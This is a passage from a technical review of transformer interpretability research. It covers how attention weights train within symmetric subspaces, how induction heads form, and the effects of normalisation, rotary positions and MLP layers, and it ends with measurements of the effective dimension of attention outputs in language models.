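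For each task, the table uses the model that worked best on longer inputs, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. When Huang and colleagues retrained models with ten random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, 56 of the 80 models decompiled. All ten models trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program, but only one of the ten trained to count from one number to another decompiled.

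Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that parts of one might, as induction heads do.

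## How training moves within the subspaces

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly computing the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss. A QK matrix acts only on states, so the directions the states occupy also limit how training can change the matrix.

### Where the gradient is zero

The score between positions n and m is h_nᵀ W_QK h_m. If g_nm is the rate at which the loss changes with this score, then

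gradient of W_QK = Σ_nm g_nm h_n h_mᵀ

where h_n h_mᵀ is the table of products of each entry of h_n with each entry of h_m. Suppose the stream has width 3 and every state has a zero in its third coordinate. For the states (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the table is

[3 1 0; 6 2 0; 0 0 0]

The third row and column are zero for every pair of states, so they are also zero in the whole gradient. Five of the nine weights therefore never receive a gradient, whatever the data or the loss.

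In suitably rotated coordinates, only a small fraction of the weight entries in Muşat and colleagues' 2,048-wide model can affect a score, and only those entries receive a gradient. Plain gradient descent leaves the others at their random starting values. AdamW, the optimiser used for this model, can change them because it rescales the gradient entry by entry in the original coordinates and slightly shrinks all weights, but these changes don't affect the output.

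Training involves both a subspace of states and a subspace of weights. A subspace of states is a set of directions in the residual stream, where each state is a list of d numbers. A QK matrix has d² entries, and a subspace of weights is a set of directions in which the whole matrix can change. If the states occupy r dimensions, the gradient of a QK matrix occupies at most r² dimensions. Symmetry in the data can reduce that number to a few without shrinking the subspace of states.

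### How symmetry leaves 19 directions

Muşat and colleagues prove such a reduction for a disentangled model with two layers of one head each. The task is again to supply the label of a query item from a list of N item-label pairs, but here the items and labels are random D-dimensional vectors, drawn anew for every sequence. Each listed item also carries a random position vector p, and its label carries Mp, where the fixed matrix M swaps the two halves of a vector. The model can therefore match an item to its label only through M. The query has no position vector.

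The input at each position has 2D numbers, and the two layers widen the state to 4D and then 8D. The three weight matrices have 4D², 16D² and 8D² entries, or 28D² in total. For D = 32, this is 28,672 entries, the same number as in the three tables that describe the ordinary model with 32 tokens and 32 positions.

The theorem has three assumptions besides the disentangled stream:

- All weights start at zero.
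- Each training step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, called the population gradient, instead of a batch of examples.
- The data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors together, leaves their distribution unchanged. (Rotations here include reflections.)

The proof rotates the data and compares the gradients before and after. Let E be any rotation of the items and labels.

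1. Suppose the weights compare token vectors only through multiples of the identity matrix. Attention scores then depend on dot products between token vectors, which the rotation does not change.
2. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and the model's output rotates by E. The correct answer also rotates by E, so the loss is unchanged.
3. Any part G of the gradient that links token vectors to token vectors becomes Eᵀ G E. But the rotated data have the same distribution as the original data, so the average gradient cannot have changed. Hence G = Eᵀ G E for every E.
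4. Only multiples of the identity satisfy this. Flipping the sign of one coordinate reverses every off-diagonal entry in its row and column, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal.

With two coordinates, for example, flipping the sign of the first turns [a b; c d] into [a −b; −c d], so b and c are zero. Swapping the coordinates then gives a = d.

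Any part of the gradient that links tokens to positions must be zero, because reversing all the position vectors while keeping the tokens fixed would change its sign. For the part that links positions to positions, the proof can use only transformations that preserve the relation between p and Mp. These constrain the gradient less and leave two possibilities, the identity and M. Zero weights have this structure and every update preserves it, so weights that start at zero keep it throughout training.

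The path subspaces determine how many directions training can move in. Each score block allows three: tokens through the identity, positions through the identity, and positions through M. The output layer has to produce a token vector, so it can only read the tokens in each path subspace, with one multiplier per subspace.

| Matrix | Blocks | Directions per block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 scores | 1 | 3 | 3 |
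| Layer 2 scores | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Output | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The total is 19 for any D and N. Each direction changes D weights together. The states still move through all their dimensions as the items and labels vary.

Muşat and colleagues checked the structure by training with batches of 512 sequences, for D = 16 and lists of 4, 8 or 16 pairs. The trained weights clearly showed the predicted pattern, although batches only approximate the population gradient.

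### Three parameters that form an induction head

Only three of the 19 numbers grew large. The first, α, makes each label attend to its own item. The second, β, makes the query attend to positions where head 1 fetched a matching item. The third, γ, makes the output layer read the token that head 2 fetched. Together they form an induction head, using the same three patterns that appeared in the ordinary model.

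To test whether the other 16 helped these three develop, Muşat and colleagues retrained the model with everything except α, β and γ held at zero. The three grew in much the same way, but slightly faster. In this task, one can therefore study how an induction head forms by following just these three numbers.

### Why the last layer learns first

To find how long this takes, Muşat and colleagues add further assumptions. The item, label and position vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The query always matches the last pair, and no position can attend to itself. Training follows the gradient continuously, which approximates training in very small steps. Only α, β and γ can change.

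The whole model then reduces to a few formulas. The last label gives its own item the fraction

a = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

of head 1's attention. The query's score for that label is βa, so its weight on the correct label is

s / (s + 2N − 1), where s = e^(βa)

The model outputs γ times the average that head 2 fetches. The loss is the squared distance from the correct label.

At the start, both heads attend equally to every position available to them. Head 2 averages 2N vectors, one of which is the correct label. Copying this average is slightly better than outputting zero, so γ grows first. With 16 pairs, copying lowers the loss only from 1 to about 0.97.

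Once γ is positive, the model benefits from attending to the correct label, so β starts to grow. But head 1 is still untrained, and only about 1/(2N) of what it copies to the label is the matching item, so the signal is weak and β grows slowly. Improving what head 1 copies doesn't help until head 2 uses it, so the gradient of α is proportional to β, and α grows last.

Muşat and colleagues define the emergence of a parameter as the moment it first reaches 1/2. They prove that γ emerges after a time proportional to N, while β and then α emerge after times proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the total time. Their simulations agree. (A summary in the paper's appendix swaps the times for α and γ, but the theorem and its proof give the order γ, β, α.)

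Their equations also give approximate constants, which the paper does not calculate. For large N, the growth rates are

- dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N
- dβ/dt ≈ γe^α/(2N²)
- dα/dt ≈ β · dβ/dt

The last of these gives α ≈ β²/2, so α is only 1/8 when β reaches 1/2 and doesn't reach 1/2 until β reaches 1. Solving for the time each takes to reach 1/2 gives about 0.69N for γ, 0.96N² for β and 1.7N² for α.

The induction head does not yet work at these thresholds. With 16 pairs and α = 1/2, the last label gives its item 5.2 per cent of head 1's attention, up from 3.2 per cent before training, and the loss has barely improved. But α and β speed up each other's growth, and by the same equations, the large fall in the loss comes at about 2.5N² for long lists. The point at which the model becomes useful therefore also follows the quadratic law, though it comes later than the point given by the formal definition.

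### Training one layer at a time

Nichani and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent can form these patterns, but they trained the layers in stages. They fixed the output layer in its final form and set all other weights to zero, apart from one block in each attention layer. The second layer's block started as a small multiple of the identity. They trained the first layer with the second frozen, then froze the first and trained the second.

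Here the first layer learns first, the reverse of the order that Muşat and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because in both, the first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of the second layer's matching step. Nichani and colleagues' model starts with a little of this strength, while a model that starts from zero has to develop it first.

The proof also explains how the first layer learns which position to attend to. Each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. The gradient for attending from a token to its parent equals a measure of mutual information, which is how much knowing one token reveals about the other. Any other earlier token is related to the current one only through the parent, so it shares less information with it. The attention weight on the parent therefore grows fastest and ends up close to one. Tokens without a parent have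 almost no gradient, so they keep attending equally to all earlier positions.

The analysis of the second layer uses symmetry. If all tokens are interchangeable, the gradient can only raise each token's match with itself relative to its match with the others, so a single number describes the whole block.

### Block-list tasks and 28 directions

Musat and colleagues extend the symmetry argument to more tasks and deeper models. In what they call a block-list task, the context is a list of short blocks of at most k tokens, and the model has to complete the last block. Examples include item-label lists (k = 2), copying the continuation of a longer phrase, and two-hop induction. In two-hop induction, the model looks up the query's label and then uses that label as the next query.

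The tokens now have fixed embeddings, and some form permanent pairs. For instance, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", so a model can memorise the pair instead of looking it up. Each block starts at a random position, so only distances within a block are informative.

Rotations no longer work as a symmetry, because a fixed vocabulary does not look the same from every angle. The proof instead swaps tokens in ways that preserve the permanent pairs. Suppose the vocabulary has two pairs, A with B and C with D. A table that stays the same under every such swap must have the form

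| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | x | y | z | z |
| **B** | y | x | z | z |
| **C** | z | z | x | y |
| **D** | z | z | y | x |

The sixteen entries take only three values: one for a token with itself, one for a token with its partner, and one for a token with an unrelated token. If the token embeddings sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry has no effect, so only two directions remain. One matches each token to itself, and the other matches each token to its partner. Positions contribute k more directions, one for each distance from 0 to k − 1.

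Each score block therefore has k + 2 directions. As before, a head in layer ℓ has (1 + H)^(2(ℓ−1)) score blocks. The output layer has two directions for each of its (1 + H)^L paths, since it can predict either the token it reads or that token's partner. For two layers of one head and blocks of two tokens, this gives

4 + 16 + 8 = 28

The nine directions beyond the earlier 19 all involve partners: one in the first layer, four in the second and four in the output.

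Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights lie in the span of these directions, the population gradient does too, so training that starts in the span stays there. They call this set of weights an invariant manifold. It is flat, so it is a subspace of the QK and output weights.

The paper requires the common tokens' embeddings to be perpendicular and to sum to zero, but nonzero perpendicular vectors cannot sum to zero. For 16 embeddings of equal length, the closest symmetric arrangement gives every pair a cosine of −1/15. The conflict seems easy to repair, since the swapping argument requires every pair of embeddings to have the same dot product, which need not be zero.

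### Memorised answers and in-context answers

Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model on lists of four pairs followed by a query. Its vocabulary had 16 common tokens with permanent partners and 64 rare tokens that the model could not memorise. Only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably. Three were α, β and γ, and the fourth, δ, made the output layer predict the current token's permanent partner.

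They then removed all weights except chosen directions and ran two tests. One used only rare tokens, so the answer had to come from the context. The other used common tokens and left the correct pair out of the context, so the answer had to come from memory.

| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | Memory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
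| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In-context accuracy was at most 0.05 when only two of α, β and γ were kept. The model had memorised the pairs almost perfectly, as the last row shows, but it rarely gave the memorised answer when the induction head was present. The induction head's contribution to the output apparently outweighed the memory even when the context did not contain the right pair.

The memorised answer develops first because it needs only one direction. It then slows the induction head, since queries that the model already answers correctly contribute almost no gradient. Let f_r be the fraction of queries that use rare tokens, and f_v the fraction of common-token queries whose answer in this context is not the usual partner. Once the memory is strong, it multiplies the induction head's gradient by

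f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If both fractions are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head receives about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. If every query uses a common token with its usual partner, the factor is zero, so the induction head receives no gradient to learn from context. The formula is exact only for an unlimited vocabulary and a perfect memory. It also assumes that the query's usual partner does not appear in an unrelated pair.

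Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the induction head's gradient is about b times as large, because each copy contributes the same signal while unrelated pairs cancel out on average. These two results help explain why rare and repeated tokens encouraged in-context learning in earlier experiments.

The trained model is a weak test of the first formula because 90 per cent of its tokens came from the rare group. With that share, the formula predicts that memorisation removes at most a tenth of the gradient.

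### Three rival induction heads

In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the three possible induction heads (in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3) compete during training. The invariant subspace has 100 dimensions, and the three circuits use seven of them. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand models in only those seven dimensions. They varied the initial strength with which layer 2 matches what head 1 fetched and the initial strength with which layer 3 matches what head 2 fetched. The other five values started at zero.

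Whether a circuit won could depend on the starting strength of connections it does not use. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when the second starting value, which belongs to it, was large. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large first value, although that connection is not part of it. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both values to be large, although it uses only the first.

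Musat and colleagues explain this by the parts that the circuits share. Both circuits that start in layer 1 need head 1 to attend to the previous position, so strengthening one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs head 2 to attend to the previous position, which conflicts with using head 2 to find the matching label. A large second value therefore promotes the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and can let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. This account fits the boundaries between winning circuits, which were sharp between competing circuits and blurred between the two that cooperate. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and a model that can use all its weights could behave differently.

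### Finding circuits automatically

The same directions can be used to reconstruct what a trained model does. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models with one head per layer on two-hop induction. The formula for the number of directions gives 1,364 for the attention layers and 64 for the output, or 1,428 in total.

Their algorithm first discards everything in the weights outside these directions. It then repeatedly removes the direction whose removal increases the loss least, stopping when removing another would push the loss above a chosen limit.

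| Weights kept | Accuracy, model 1 | Accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| The 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Recovered circuit | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| Circuit without helpers | 0.594 (4 directions) | 0.719 (4 directions) |

The sequence B C A B A illustrates the second model's circuit. The final A leads to B, and B leads to C, which is the answer.

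1. Head 1 copies each pair's first token to its second. The C now carries B, and the second B carries A.
2. At the second B, head 2 looks for a position that carries B. It finds C and copies it.
3. At the final A, head 3 looks for a position that carries A. It finds the second B and copies its whole state, including the C that head 2 put there.
4. The output layer reads C from the subspace for the path through heads 2 and 3.

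The answer therefore comes through a virtual head, which a single lookup does not need. This route was possible because, in the training data, the second lookup's pair always came earlier in the context than the first's.

In the first model, removing three helper directions lowered accuracy from 0.922 to 0.594. The paper's main text understates this effect by describing it as marginal, while an appendix describes it as much more than a slight refinement. In the second model, the single helper made head 2 lower the score of positions whose own token matched the query, which can correct the error that the three basic patterns cause at the first pair.

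### How far the theorems reach

Musat and colleagues prove that the subspace of weights is invariant, but not that it is attractive. Weights that start exactly in it stay there, but weights that start nearby might approach it, remain at a distance or drift away. Real models start with random weights, and batches of data add noise at every step. The evidence that training approaches the subspace is experimental. In the two-layer model, the weights aligned more closely with it during training. In the five-layer models, trained with AdamW, discarding everything outside the subspace did not reduce accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were designed to have the required symmetry.

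A more serious limitation is that the theorem fixes every OV matrix and gives each head's output its own perpendicular subspace. The experiments used widths that allow this exactly: 128 for two layers, 256 for three and 1,024 for five. The limitation does not apply to the 19-dimensional result, because a disentangled model has no OV matrices.

In an ordinary model, training also changes V. With u_n for the average of the states that a head computes at position n, the gradient is

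gradient of V = Σ_n e_n u_nᵀ

where e_n is the rate at which the loss changes with what the head writes at n. The average u_n lies in the subspace of states, so training can change only how V treats directions the states occupy. But e_n depends on what the later layers and the output layer read, and it can point in directions that no state has used before. Training can therefore turn a head's output towards new directions. The bound on the number of dimensions still holds after every step, but the subspace itself can move, along with the weight directions defined from it.

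Musat and colleagues sketch an extension to trainable OV matrices, in which each matrix would keep token and position information apart, but they leave the proof to future work. Their ordinary two-layer model did train its OV matrices, and the same three patterns dominated its weights, which suggests that the conclusion can still hold in that case.

The number of weight directions also stays small only in small models. With twelve heads per layer and blocks of two tokens, the formula gives about 232 million directions for the fourth layer alone. At a width of 768, that layer's twelve QK matrices have only 7.1 million entries, so the directions cannot all be independent.

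Finally, the reduction depends on tokens being interchangeable. Musat and colleagues show how to count the directions for other relations between tokens. If pairs have an order, so that A leads to B but B does not lead to A, and some tokens belong to no pair, the two token directions become five. If no two tokens are interchangeable, every entry of the token table is a separate direction, and there is no reduction from symmetry. Words in a real language are much closer to this last case. For a language model, only the first and weakest limit remains, that a QK matrix receives no gradient in directions the states never occupy, and this limit rules out nothing once the states span the whole stream.

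## What normalisation, biases, rotary positions and MLP layers change

Full language models have MLP layers and normalisation, many have biases, and most current ones use rotary positions instead of position embeddings. The attention-only proof leaves these parts out. With small changes, it still works for models with normalisation, biases and rotary positions, but almost none of its conclusion holds once MLP layers are added.

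### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers entering a layer at a stable scale. It subtracts the average of a vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In the usual arrangement, called Pre-Norm, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalised.

Subtracting the average and applying the gains are both fixed linear operations, so a single matrix G can do both. If s_m is the standard deviation at position m and b is the bias, a head reads (1/s_m) G h_m + b from that position. Its update to the state at n is therefore

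V G Σ_m (A_nm / s_m) h_m + V b

The sum is still a weighted combination of earlier states, so the induction works as before, with VG in place of V and one extra constant vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the division by s_m as a variable reweighting of the paths through that layer. They point out that this makes it hard to compare paths that go through different layers, such as a single head and a virtual head.

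The weights A_nm / s_m no longer sum to one. The proof doesn't depend on that sum, but the finer count of dimensions did. In the two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues, seven equations between the coefficient totals reduced the bound from 256 dimensions to 249. With normalisation, the token and position totals are still equal within each block, but totals can differ between blocks. Only four equations remain, so the bound is 252, leaving biases aside.

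The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, so each layer multiplies everything already in the stream by G. The vector t_cat for "cat" becomes G t_cat even if no head acts on it. This moves the subspaces but adds no dimensions to them apart from the bias.

### When one subspace rescales another

Dividing by the standard deviation makes every coefficient depend on the whole state, including directions that an attention head ignores. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that this could disrupt heads that rely on a single subspace. They analyse division by the vector's length, which is proportional to the standard deviation when the entries average zero.

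Suppose a state has a position part of length 12 and a perpendicular token part. If the token part has length 9, the whole state has length 15, and normalisation scales the position part by 1/15, to 0.8. If the token part has length 16, the whole state has length 20, and the position part shrinks to 0.6. Even a head that reads only positions would therefore get a key a quarter shorter for the second token.

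Menary and colleagues prove that Pre-Norm avoids this interference only if the parts that heads read separately are all perpendicular and each has a constant length. Path subspaces can easily violate the constant-length condition. For example, if token embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, a head that averages the whole context and preserves lengths when it writes will write a token part of length 1 for the context "A A A A" but 0.5 for "A B C D".

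When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes of scale have little effect unless they change which position has the highest score. Menary and colleagues call such a switch "circuit collapse". If two positions have scores of 100 and 90, the first gets almost all the weight. If the first position's key shrinks by 6 per cent and the second's grows by 6 per cent, the scores become 94 and 95.4, and the second position gets about 80 per cent of the weight. Rescaling the query alone can't cause a switch, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

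One paper compares Pre-Norm with an alternative called QKV-Norm in small transformers trained to do addition. QKV-Norm normalises the queries, keys and values after the head's matrices have picked out the relevant subspaces, so the subspaces only have to be linearly independent.

| Accuracy per token | Pre-Norm | QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sums like those in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Unfamiliar sums of intermediate complexity | 87.5% | 82.5% |
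| More complex sums | 66.7% | 46.8% |

In the Pre-Norm model, 90 per cent of the states that heads attended to had lengths within 20 per cent of the median, weighting each state by the attention it received. QKV-Norm allowed a much wider spread, as the theory predicts.

Menary and colleagues then added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and head outputs in the trained Pre-Norm model. Noise of 1 per cent in all layers at once lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent. Most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention. Heads with at least 95 per cent of their weight on one position were stable at that level, and 1 per cent of their attention patterns collapsed when the noise reached 11 per cent. In two variants of the model, the same proportion collapsed at 7.5 and 5.5 per cent noise.

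These figures measure how sensitive the model is to interference, but Menary and colleagues did not observe interference directly. A model can adapt during training to the variation in length it normally meets, whereas the added noise was random and new to it. QKV-Norm should prevent much of the interference, yet the QKV-Norm model did worse than the Pre-Norm model on unfamiliar sums, so interference is probably not what limited the Pre-Norm model there.

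### Biases

A bias is a learned vector that a layer adds to its output regardless of its input. If a head adds the same bias to every value vector, the weighted average of the values includes that bias unchanged, because the attention weights sum to one. The head therefore adds the same vector at every position of every text.

Later heads transform this constant and, without normalisation, again give it a total weight of one. Every state after a given layer is then shifted by the same fixed vector, which adds at most one dimension to the span of the states. With normalisation, later heads can scale the constant by varying amounts, and it behaves like an extra embedding present in every state. In the 2,048-wide model, D_0 would rise from 64 to 65 and the final bound from 256 to 260. Elhage and colleagues treat biases the same way, by giving the stream a coordinate that is always one.

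Query and key biases change only the scores. Multiplying out

(W_Q h_n + b_Q) · (W_K h_m + b_K)

gives four terms. The two that contain b_K don't depend on m, so the softmax cancels them and the key bias has no effect. The query bias leaves the term b_Q · W_K h_m, which makes some positions more attractive to every query.

### Rotary positions

Rotary position encoding splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends only on the difference between their angles, so the score becomes

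(W_Q h_n)ᵀ R(m − n) (W_K h_m)

where R(m − n) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the positions. The rotation happens while the head computes its scores. It adds nothing to the stream and does not affect the values.

With rotary positions, the embedding subspace contains only token directions. A rotary version of the 2,048-wide model would start with 32 dimensions instead of 64, and its bound after two layers would be 128 instead of 256. When positions have embeddings, one head can copy an earlier token's position and a later head can use it to choose where to attend. Elhage and colleagues note that keeping positions out of the stream, as their own models do, rules out this kind of algorithm.

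An induction head can still attend to the previous token, since R(m − n) can make the attention score highest at a distance of one. For this to work the same way for all tokens, the queries and keys need a component that doesn't depend on the token, which biases can supply. With rotary positions the key bias no longer cancels, because its rotation depends on m.

The coefficients can encode absolute position even when the stream has no position directions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to two sources, one of which is the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a head gives every position the same score, a marker at the start of the text has weight 1/n at position n, so the marker's coefficient reveals the absolute position.

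The second source is the residual stream at the first position. This position can attend only to itself, so its state at every layer depends only on the first token, and later heads can use it as a fixed reference.

Ruscio and colleagues found both sources in Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models. The effect was concentrated in the first few positions. Among the first five, the attention rule accounted for 62 per cent of it in Llama, 80 in Qwen and 49 in Mistral. The split is approximate because they obtained it by letting every position attend to every other, which also changes the states.

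### MLP layers

An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which, as Wang puts it, reads in one direction and writes in another. A neuron with input direction r and output direction w adds

φ(r · h) w

to the state h, where φ is a non-linear activation function. The direction w is fixed, so a weak form of the claim survives. After the layer, the state lies in the old subspace plus the span of the neurons' output directions.

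An MLP layer with k neurons adds at most k dimensions. If the 2,048-wide model had an MLP of 100 neurons at the end, its bound would rise from 256 to 356, which would still leave most of the stream unused. But standard MLPs have about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which is 8,192 here. Their output directions normally span the whole stream, so the bound rules out nothing from the first such layer onwards.

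The labels fail even when the MLP is small. Suppose r · h is 1 if either the current token is "cream" or a head has copied "ice" from the previous position, and 2 if both are true. The neuron subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs zero for either word alone and 0.5 w for the pair. The 0.5 can't be divided into a contribution from "ice" and one from "cream", since each contributes nothing without the other. Later heads carry w forward as V w, so w acts as a new embedding that represents a combination of tokens instead of a single token.

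Path expansion still works before and after the neurons. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues write the input to each neuron as a sum over paths, which shows how strongly each token excites or inhibits the neuron, directly or through each head. Ignoring normalisation, the output scores are also linear in the activations of the last MLP layer. But in a deep model, most paths cross several MLP layers, and the expansion has to start again after each one.

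### Writing a neuron as an attention head

A neuron is nevertheless equivalent to an unusual kind of attention head. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove this for neurons with the activation function

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

which is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The construction works as follows.

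1. Add one extra token, called the bias token, and one extra coordinate to the stream. The bias token has a 1 in the extra coordinate and zeros elsewhere. All other tokens have a 0 there.
2. Give each neuron its own head of width one, which can attend only to the current position and the bias token.
3. Let the head score the current position 0 and the bias token −r · h. The softmax then gives the current position a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−r · h)).
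4. Choose an OV matrix that turns h into (r · h) w and the bias token into zero. The head's output is the weight times (r · h) w, which is exactly SiLU(r · h) w.

If r · h is 2, the current position gets a weight of 0.88 and the head writes 1.76 w. If r · h is −2, the weight is 0.12 and the head writes −0.24 w. The softmax thus replaces the activation function. Rescaled versions of SiLU also approximate other common activation functions, with a maximum error of about 0.02 for GeLU, which many language models use.

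Replacing every neuron in this way turns a whole transformer into an attention-only model. The proof assumes that layer normalisation leaves the extra coordinate unchanged, but ordinary layer normalisation would change it, so the converted model has to normalise only the original coordinates.

The conversion requires many more attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 per layer, and converting its MLP layers would add 49,152 to each layer. Huben and Morris observe that GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers but would need about 500 times as many heads.

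The new heads also need a mask that hides every position except the current one and the bias token, whereas the usual mask hides only later positions. Huben and Morris show how to imitate any stricter mask using only the attention scores. They give the stream one extra coordinate per position and add a very large number to the scores of the permitted positions. For the largest GPT-2 model they give this number as 1.6 billion, though their bound on the size of the QK matrix implies about 13 billion. They expect such large weights to interfere with training. The bias token would also have to come first in the text so that every position could attend to it.

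The limit on directions still holds, because the converted model is attention-only and every state is again a sum of embeddings that have passed through fixed matrices. But the limit depends on the number and width of the heads. Each new head can add one dimension, so a layer with four times as many heads as the stream has dimensions can fill the stream. Converting a full model with the shape of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, would give about 1.7 × 10^55 paths, compared with 2.3 × 10^13 for its attention layers alone.

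Attention can therefore also write a separate vector for "cream" preceded by "ice", if the model has a head that maps both words to multiples of the same direction w and whose attention weight makes the result nearly zero unless both words are present. This stays within the limit because each word on its own already has a path to w, and the coefficient of w encodes the combination.

### The proposed extension to full transformers

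Musat and colleagues prove a theorem that training which starts in a small subspace of weights stays there. They state that it extends naturally to transformers with MLP layers and layer normalisation, and give the argument in an appendix. The argument requires that swapping interchangeable tokens or shifting all positions changes each added layer's output in the same way as its input.

The argument works for layer normalisation if all the gains are equal and fixed. Swaps and shifts preserve the length of a state, and they also preserve the average of its entries because the appendix assumes that the embeddings are perpendicular to the vector of ones. For learned gains, the appendix requires that applying the theorem's token and position matrices to the vector of ones produces the gains. But these matrices send every vector perpendicular to the embeddings to zero, including the vector of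 ones, so the condition as written allows only gains of zero.

For MLP layers, Musat and colleagues divide the neurons into a token group and a position group. If each token has its own neuron, swapping tokens only reorders the neurons, and it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after the activation function. Shifting positions, however, rotates pairs of coordinates, and then the order does matter. Take the pair (1, 1), a rotation by 90 degrees and an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

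- Rotating first gives (−1, 1), which the activation function turns into (0, 1).
- Applying the activation function first leaves (1, 1), which the rotation turns into (−1, 1).

The appendix treats the two cases alike, so its proof fails for neurons that read positions. A narrower version, in which the MLP layers read and write only token information, seems sound. It would still depend on the theorem's other assumptions, including fixed OV matrices that write to perpendicular subspaces.

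An MLP layer with the required weights writes only to path subspaces that are already in use. It changes the coefficients but adds no directions, so the original claim about the residual stream, including the labels, would hold for the whole model. The appendix does not draw this conclusion.

The extension achieves this by excluding most of what MLP layers do in practice. A permitted neuron responds to one token and its permanent partner, in whichever path subspaces they appear. It could detect "cream" preceded by "ice" if the two were permanent partners, but not an arbitrary pair of words. Musat and colleagues trained attention-only models, which offer no evidence that real MLP layers develop this structure. An ordinary MLP layer also starts with random weights outside the permitted subspace, where the theorem does not apply.

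## How much head outputs overlap in trained language models

When the heads of a layer together have as many output dimensions as the stream, one has to measure whether they write to separate subspaces, and the result depends on how dimension is defined. The exact dimension used so far is the dimension of the span, which counts every direction in which the vectors vary at all. By this definition, the activations of a real model usually fill the stream, because rounding errors alone add a little variation in every direction. Researchers therefore often measure an effective dimension, which gives less weight to directions with little variation.

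### From exact to effective dimension

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used a definition based on entropy. They collected ten million output vectors from an attention layer, subtracted their average and calculated the singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along a set of perpendicular directions. With σ_k for the k-th singular value, the definition is

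p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective dimension = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

If the vectors vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others, the effective dimension is r. If they vary in two directions with standard deviations of 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective dimension is 1.38, although the exact dimension is 2.

The measure gives weak directions more weight than their share of the variance. If half the directions of a stream have a tenth of the standard deviation of the other half, the weak half holds only 1 per cent of the variance, but the effective dimension is still 68 per cent of the width. A result of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the stream is empty, or that the vectors spread evenly over the other 60 per cent.

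### What attention layers write

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has a width of 4,096, the attention output had an effective dimension of 2,523 (62 per cent of the width) and the residual stream had one of 3,611 (88 per cent). Wang and colleagues summarise their results across models as about 60 per cent for attention outputs and about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the results in their appendix vary more than this. The table gives the appendix results for the middle layers of other models, converted to percentages of the width.

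| Model | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Mixed English | 67 | 92 | 85 |
| Pythia-160M | Mixed English | 57 | 77 | 86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mixed English | 65 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed English | 44 | 58 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 58 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code | 59 | 85 | 49 |

Attention outputs had a lower effective dimension than MLP outputs in every case. The residual stream was less consistent, and its effective dimension was lower than the attention output's in two of the Qwen3 measurements. A few directions with very large variation are enough to make it this low, because their shares p_k make up most of the total.

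A second test measured how many directions the model needs for its predictions. Wang and colleagues deleted one activation of Llama-3.1-8B, restored only its strongest directions and checked how much of the increase in loss this reversed. Reversing 99 per cent of the increase required 39 per cent of the directions for the attention output, 95 per cent for the MLP output and 97 per cent for the residual stream. The true contrast may be even larger, because deleting the whole residual stream should do far more damage than deleting one attention output, which makes 99 per cent recovery a looser standard for the stream.

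### Whether overlap between heads is the cause

Overlap can lower the effective dimension without changing the exact one. Suppose two heads of width one write independent outputs, each with variance 1, along two unit vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, both dimensions are 2. If their cosine is 0.8, the summed output has variance 1.8 along the direction midway between them and 0.2 perpendicular to it. The effective dimension falls to 1.75, but the exact dimension stays at 2 unless the vectors are parallel.

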